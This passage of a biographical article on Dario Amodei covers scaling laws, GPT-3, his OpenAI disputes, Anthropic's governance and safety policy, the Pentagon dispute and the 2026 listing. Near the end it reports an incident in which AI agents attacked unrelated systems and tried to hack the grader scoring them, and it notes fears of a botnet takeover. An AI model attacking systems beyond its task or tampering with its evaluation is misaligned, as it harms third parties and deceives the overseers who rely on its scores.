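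The exponent is small, so improvement is slow but steady. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 per cent. From GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to the 175 billion of its successor, GPT-3, the law predicts

L(GPT-3) / L(GPT-2) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

or a fall of about 30 per cent, from roughly 2.30 to 1.60. A loss of 2.30 is what a model would get if it always narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely options, and 1.60 corresponds to five. This was a forecast that someone could take to a board before spending the money. It did not tell anyone what a model with a loss of 1.60 would be able to do.

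Part of the paper was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models. They found that size and data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The usual rule of thumb drawn from their work is 20 tokens of text per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute. The earlier paper's main claim still held, since loss fell predictably with compute.

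Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that he and his colleagues had measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and had forecast that the trends would hold for models costing billions. He said that in 2019 they expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. That has happened, and by August 2026 Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $70 billion a year, according to 凤凰网.

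It is harder to say how much of this is due to scale. Amodei estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year, while spending rose about tenfold. Developers have also come to rely on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they answer, which the 2020 equations don't cover. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in 2025 that human-level AI would need further breakthroughs. Progress has not stalled since, which favours Amodei's forecast but doesn't show that the original approach would have been enough on its own.

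### GPT-3

Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei between 50 and 60 per cent of its compute to build GPT-3, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, presented the model in May 2020. Its design was again close to that of the previous model. GPT-3 had 96 layers, could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The team also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to measure the effect of size alone.

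The main finding was that GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Someone who wanted translations could type a few English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 per cent with a few examples, against a previous record of 68 per cent. It answered 71.2 per cent of the questions in a trivia test without looking anything up. People who read short news articles could tell GPT-3's from human ones only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

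A smooth loss curve reveals little about particular skills such as arithmetic. Given a few examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 per cent of the time, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its longer texts lost coherence and repeated themselves. A bug had let some test questions into the training data, and the team left them there because retraining the model would have cost too much.

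The clearest credit in Amodei's biographies is for GPT-3, because the paper lists him as leader of the research. Other credits are less precise. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab says that he "set the overall research direction" at OpenAI, whereas the summary on Lessie AI names him as one of two people who did so. The World Economic Forum calls him "co-creator of ChatGPT", but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years after he left. He did not create the product, though he had a large part in the earlier work behind it, since ChatGPT was built on successors of GPT-3 and trained with RLHF.

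### Control, credit and Greg Brockman

The quarrels that ended with Amodei's departure began years before GPT-3. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, carried in To Vima, based on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the leaders, most of them unnamed. In 2017 Musk asked OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed, and between 10 and 20 per cent of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs. Amodei found this needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

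When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

Amodei also wanted more control for himself. In 2018 he proposed that any government or company given access to AGI should have to respect democracy and human rights, but other managers rejected this because OpenAI had no way to judge who qualified. That December, according to the New York Times profile of November 2026 as summarised by 凤凰网, the researcher Joshua Achiam told Altman that Amodei should not become the company's chief ethics officer. Achiam wanted several people with different views, ideally some from outside, to share the role so that the head of research would not be judging his own compliance. People who knew of the dispute recalled that Amodei raised his voice and insisted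 that nobody was better suited to the job. Achiam's objection was a good one, and it resembles what Amodei's side later said about letting OpenAI's leaders police themselves.

The language project caused the worst fight. Brockman wanted to work on it, and the Amodeis refused to let him. Two people told the Times that Dario Amodei repeatedly threatened to resign unless Altman kept Brockman off it. The Journal's sources say that Amodei told a staff meeting that one of his reasons was Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman, and that this mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave way. The two newspapers' accounts agree in substance, but they may share some sources.

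Altman's email of November 2019 is better evidence than any of these later recollections because it was written at the time. In it, Altman promised Amodei the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and noted that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Recognition and Amodei's manner towards colleagues were therefore already issues a year before he left, though there may have been others.

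The truce lasted a few months. Altman then accused Dario and Daniela of getting colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and named another executive as his source. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman denied having said it, and the Amodeis shouted at him. This account comes from the Journal's sources, and no public document confirms it. In March 2020 Altman had the executives review one another in writing, and Brockman's review of Daniela started another argument.

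### Rival accounts of the departure

Amodei has always said he left over safety and a lack of trust in OpenAI's leaders. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the leaders had mostly accepted the scaling hypothesis, but that on the need to build the technology properly, he and his future co-founders "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He told Big Technology that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people" and that someone who works for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad". At OpenAI, he trained the models but did not decide when to release them, whom to hire or how the company presented itself.

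In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei rejected the popular explanation that he left OpenAI over Microsoft's investment or over selling the technology, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He cared about how a company commercialised its technology, and thought it more useful to pursue his own approach with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's. However, one unnamed former OpenAI executive told The Information that Microsoft's $1 billion investment was delayed by several months in 2019 because the safety team feared that the unfinished GPT-3 might already be AGI. If that recollection is accurate, Amodei's side had at least made the deal harder.

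Clark told Big Technology that the situation was exhausting because the group spent half its time "trying to convince other people of views that we held" and the other half working. He also said that Amodei cared so much because Amodei assumed the technology would work, and that anyone who assumes this has to worry about safety.

OpenAI was friendly in public. Its *Organizational update* of December 2020 said the leavers' new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Altman looked forward to working with them. Amodei told the staff that "we share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence". Leavers and employers usually talk like this, so these statements are weak evidence of why the group left. By 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson was answering his criticism by saying that the company's choices on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across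 the industry, "including at Anthropic". Some people inside OpenAI had concluded that he was using safety to gain control of the company.

The last negotiations support both readings. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, the Journal reports, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Those demands were about power, but in his final weeks he also wrote a long memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the best mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Amodei expected to build something as consequential as AGI and so had reason to care who was in charge of it, which made his concern for safety hard to separate from his fight for control. Concern for safety doesn't, however,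 explain the resentment over publicity and credit.

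## Founding and running Anthropic, 2021–2026

Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him founded Anthropic in early 2021. After years of quarrels over who should control a company that might build AGI, they had to decide that for their own company. Some accounts list eight founders, usually including Ben Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, lists seven: Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others. Seven is the safer number because a company can be sued over errors in its prospectus.

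### Who can overrule him

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. This status allows the directors to give up profit for safety without failing in their duty to shareholders, but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

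Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply some outside pressure. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of stock lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. But the founders have a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else stockholders decide, including who fills the remaining board seats. After reading the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can prevail against Amodei only when enough founders or employees refuse to back him. That would be a stronger check than he faced as head of research at OpenAI, but a weaker one than the Trust's power to elect most of the board suggests.

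Dario Amodei leaves most of the management to his sister, Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. According to the Wall Street Journal, she oversees daily operations and the executive team, while he acts as "ideological leader" and has one direct report. This leaves him time to work on research strategy and write long essays.

In November 2023, just after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board asked Amodei to replace him and raised the idea of merging Anthropic with OpenAI. Amodei declined both proposals. Three years earlier, he had demanded to report directly to that board as a condition of staying at OpenAI.

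### Investors and customers

Much of the early money came from people who took AI risk seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on the subject, was among the first to invest. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested about $500 million. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investor site Augment, dates the investment to 2021, though Anthropic announced the funding round in April 2022. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he cared about AI safety, but that warning signs had led Anthropic to give him only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake of roughly 8 per cent in 2024, for $884 million according to Augment.

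Amodei chose to sell mainly to businesses, while OpenAI became famous for a consumer chatbot. He explained to Big Technology that if a model's knowledge of biochemistry improves from undergraduate to graduate level, few people chatting with it will notice, but a drug company will pay much more for it. Business customers therefore reward the improvements he expected more compute to bring.

### The race to the top

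*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives Amodei's fullest argument for why a company that thinks AI may be catastrophic should still build it. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. Several companies can build powerful AI, he says, so one company's refusal would not prevent it. In his view, a careful company that also succeeds commercially can change how the others behave, because they can adopt the safety methods it publishes and must match its practices or lose staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top".

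For example, when a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he doesn't name the companies or the practices.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, so outsiders could follow what happened to it. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Amodei explained the levels to Lex Fridman in 2024. A chess program is at level 1 because it can't do serious harm. A level 2 model might discuss bioweapons but would add little to what a search engine finds. Level 3 starts when a model would substantially help a group without a state's resources to cause a catastrophe, and level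 4 when it would add to the abilities of a state or become a main source of danger itself. If tests showed that a model had reached a level, the policy required Anthropic to have the matching security and safeguards in place, and to pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei's argument predicts this, though governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors raced ahead. Job candidates and customers may reward a company for having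 a good policy, but the reward would have to be enormous to make up for months without a new model, and Anthropic evidently decided that it wouldn't be.

### From "Machines of Loving Grace" to a call for delay

Amodei has written about both the benefits and the dangers of AI throughout this period, but his public emphasis has moved from the benefits to the dangers. "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

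In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". He had earlier given a range of 10 to 25 per cent. Neither figure is based on a published calculation, and in November 2026 he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The 25 per cent figure is best read as showing how worried he was that autumn.

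On 26 January 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). It covered AI systems with harmful goals of their own, biological weapons and surveillance by authoritarian governments. He criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for sounding like religion or science fiction, but thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he was complaining that politics moved too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

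In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology that he warned about the risks of AI so that its development would not have to slow down. On 12 September 2026 he used an essay to ask the industry to slow down. The 3,800-word essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for the change. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thought this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer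 systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had raised the possibility that agents might tamper with the source of their own reward. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

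His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that these can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has since begun working with evaluators. But evaluators can only report a company's pace, and the steps that would slow progress depend on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not limit its pace alone.

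In November Amodei went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards these principles. He still thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

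In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He has a point about the research, but waiting has also made an agreement much harder to reach, because the companies that would have to slow down, including Anthropic, now have far more money at stake.

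### The Pentagon dispute

At OpenAI, Amodei had wanted to restrict which governments could have AGI. In 2026 he took a narrower position, which concerned how AI could be used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also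 told the whole government to stop using them.

Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The objection to weapons could lapse as models improve. The Pentagon denied that it wanted to use Claude for either purpose and insisted that a supplier should not decide such matters.

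Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, which sent the case to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March, finding that the government's conduct looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation", or punishment for protected speech. In August she struck down one of the designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that restrictions built into Claude could make it fail during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic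 as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Her argument looks stronger. A fear that Claude might refuse an order is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy something else, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in the contract, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the court yet to decide, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

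### The stock market listing

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the dispute. The company filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and a public one on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports that 980 million shares sold at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.34 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, and the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. Technology shares had recently fallen, and many observers saw the listing as a test of investors' appetite for AI stocks, according to Xinhua.

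Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 13 times the figure for the same period of 2025. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, which was mostly an accounting effect. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to notes that investors could exchange for shares, which the company had to revalue as its own value rose. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

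Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go if people paid little attention to safety and how it would go if they were obsessed with it. The seven founders say they plan to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would keep an average of $4 billion each. Giving away the shares would not reduce their control, because the founders' special share carries votes but no claim on profits.

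TIME magazine has honoured Amodei several times. Its list of influential people in AI is separate from the general TIME100.

| Year | Honour from TIME |
|---|---|
| 2023 | TIME100 AI, the list for artificial intelligence |
| 2025 | TIME100, the general list of the world's 100 most influential people |
| 2025 | Person of the Year, as one of the "Architects of AI" |
| 2026 | TIME100, together with Daniela Amodei |

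### His critics and his replies

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and told Big Technology that he had never said anything like it. Amodei's argument for a race to the top depends on other companies building AI too, so Huang misdescribed it. Huang also has a commercial reason to dislike Amodei, who wants strict limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

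Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a milder form of the complaint that is harder to dismiss. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei can fairly reply that he has asked for outside evaluators and for laws. But until governments pass those laws, he and his co-founders decide how cautious Anthropic can be while still competing.

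Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity as nonsense, arguing that language models can't really plan, remember or understand the physical world. In 2025 he called Amodei deluded about the power of current systems, and said that someone who believes AI is so dangerous and keeps building it must be either dishonest or convinced of his own superiority. LeCun's technical argument now looks much weaker, because by the summer of 2026 agents were organising attacks that nobody had asked for. Those attacks don't prove that AI could cause extinction, but they make the limits of AI systems a poor reason to dismiss the risk. Amodei answers the criticism of his motives by saying that abstaining would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

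Anyone can give that answer, which weakens it. Musk backed OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, and Amodei started Anthropic because he didn't trust OpenAI's leaders. Both laboratories were justified on safety grounds, and both added to the competition. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He wrote in November 2026 that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes in handling this tension.

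In his defence, he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In the best-known case, Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race started anyway. The episode shows restraint, but it also supports his view that one company's restraint achieves little. The prospectus weakens his defence. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Anthropic filed the prospectus six weeks after Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all".
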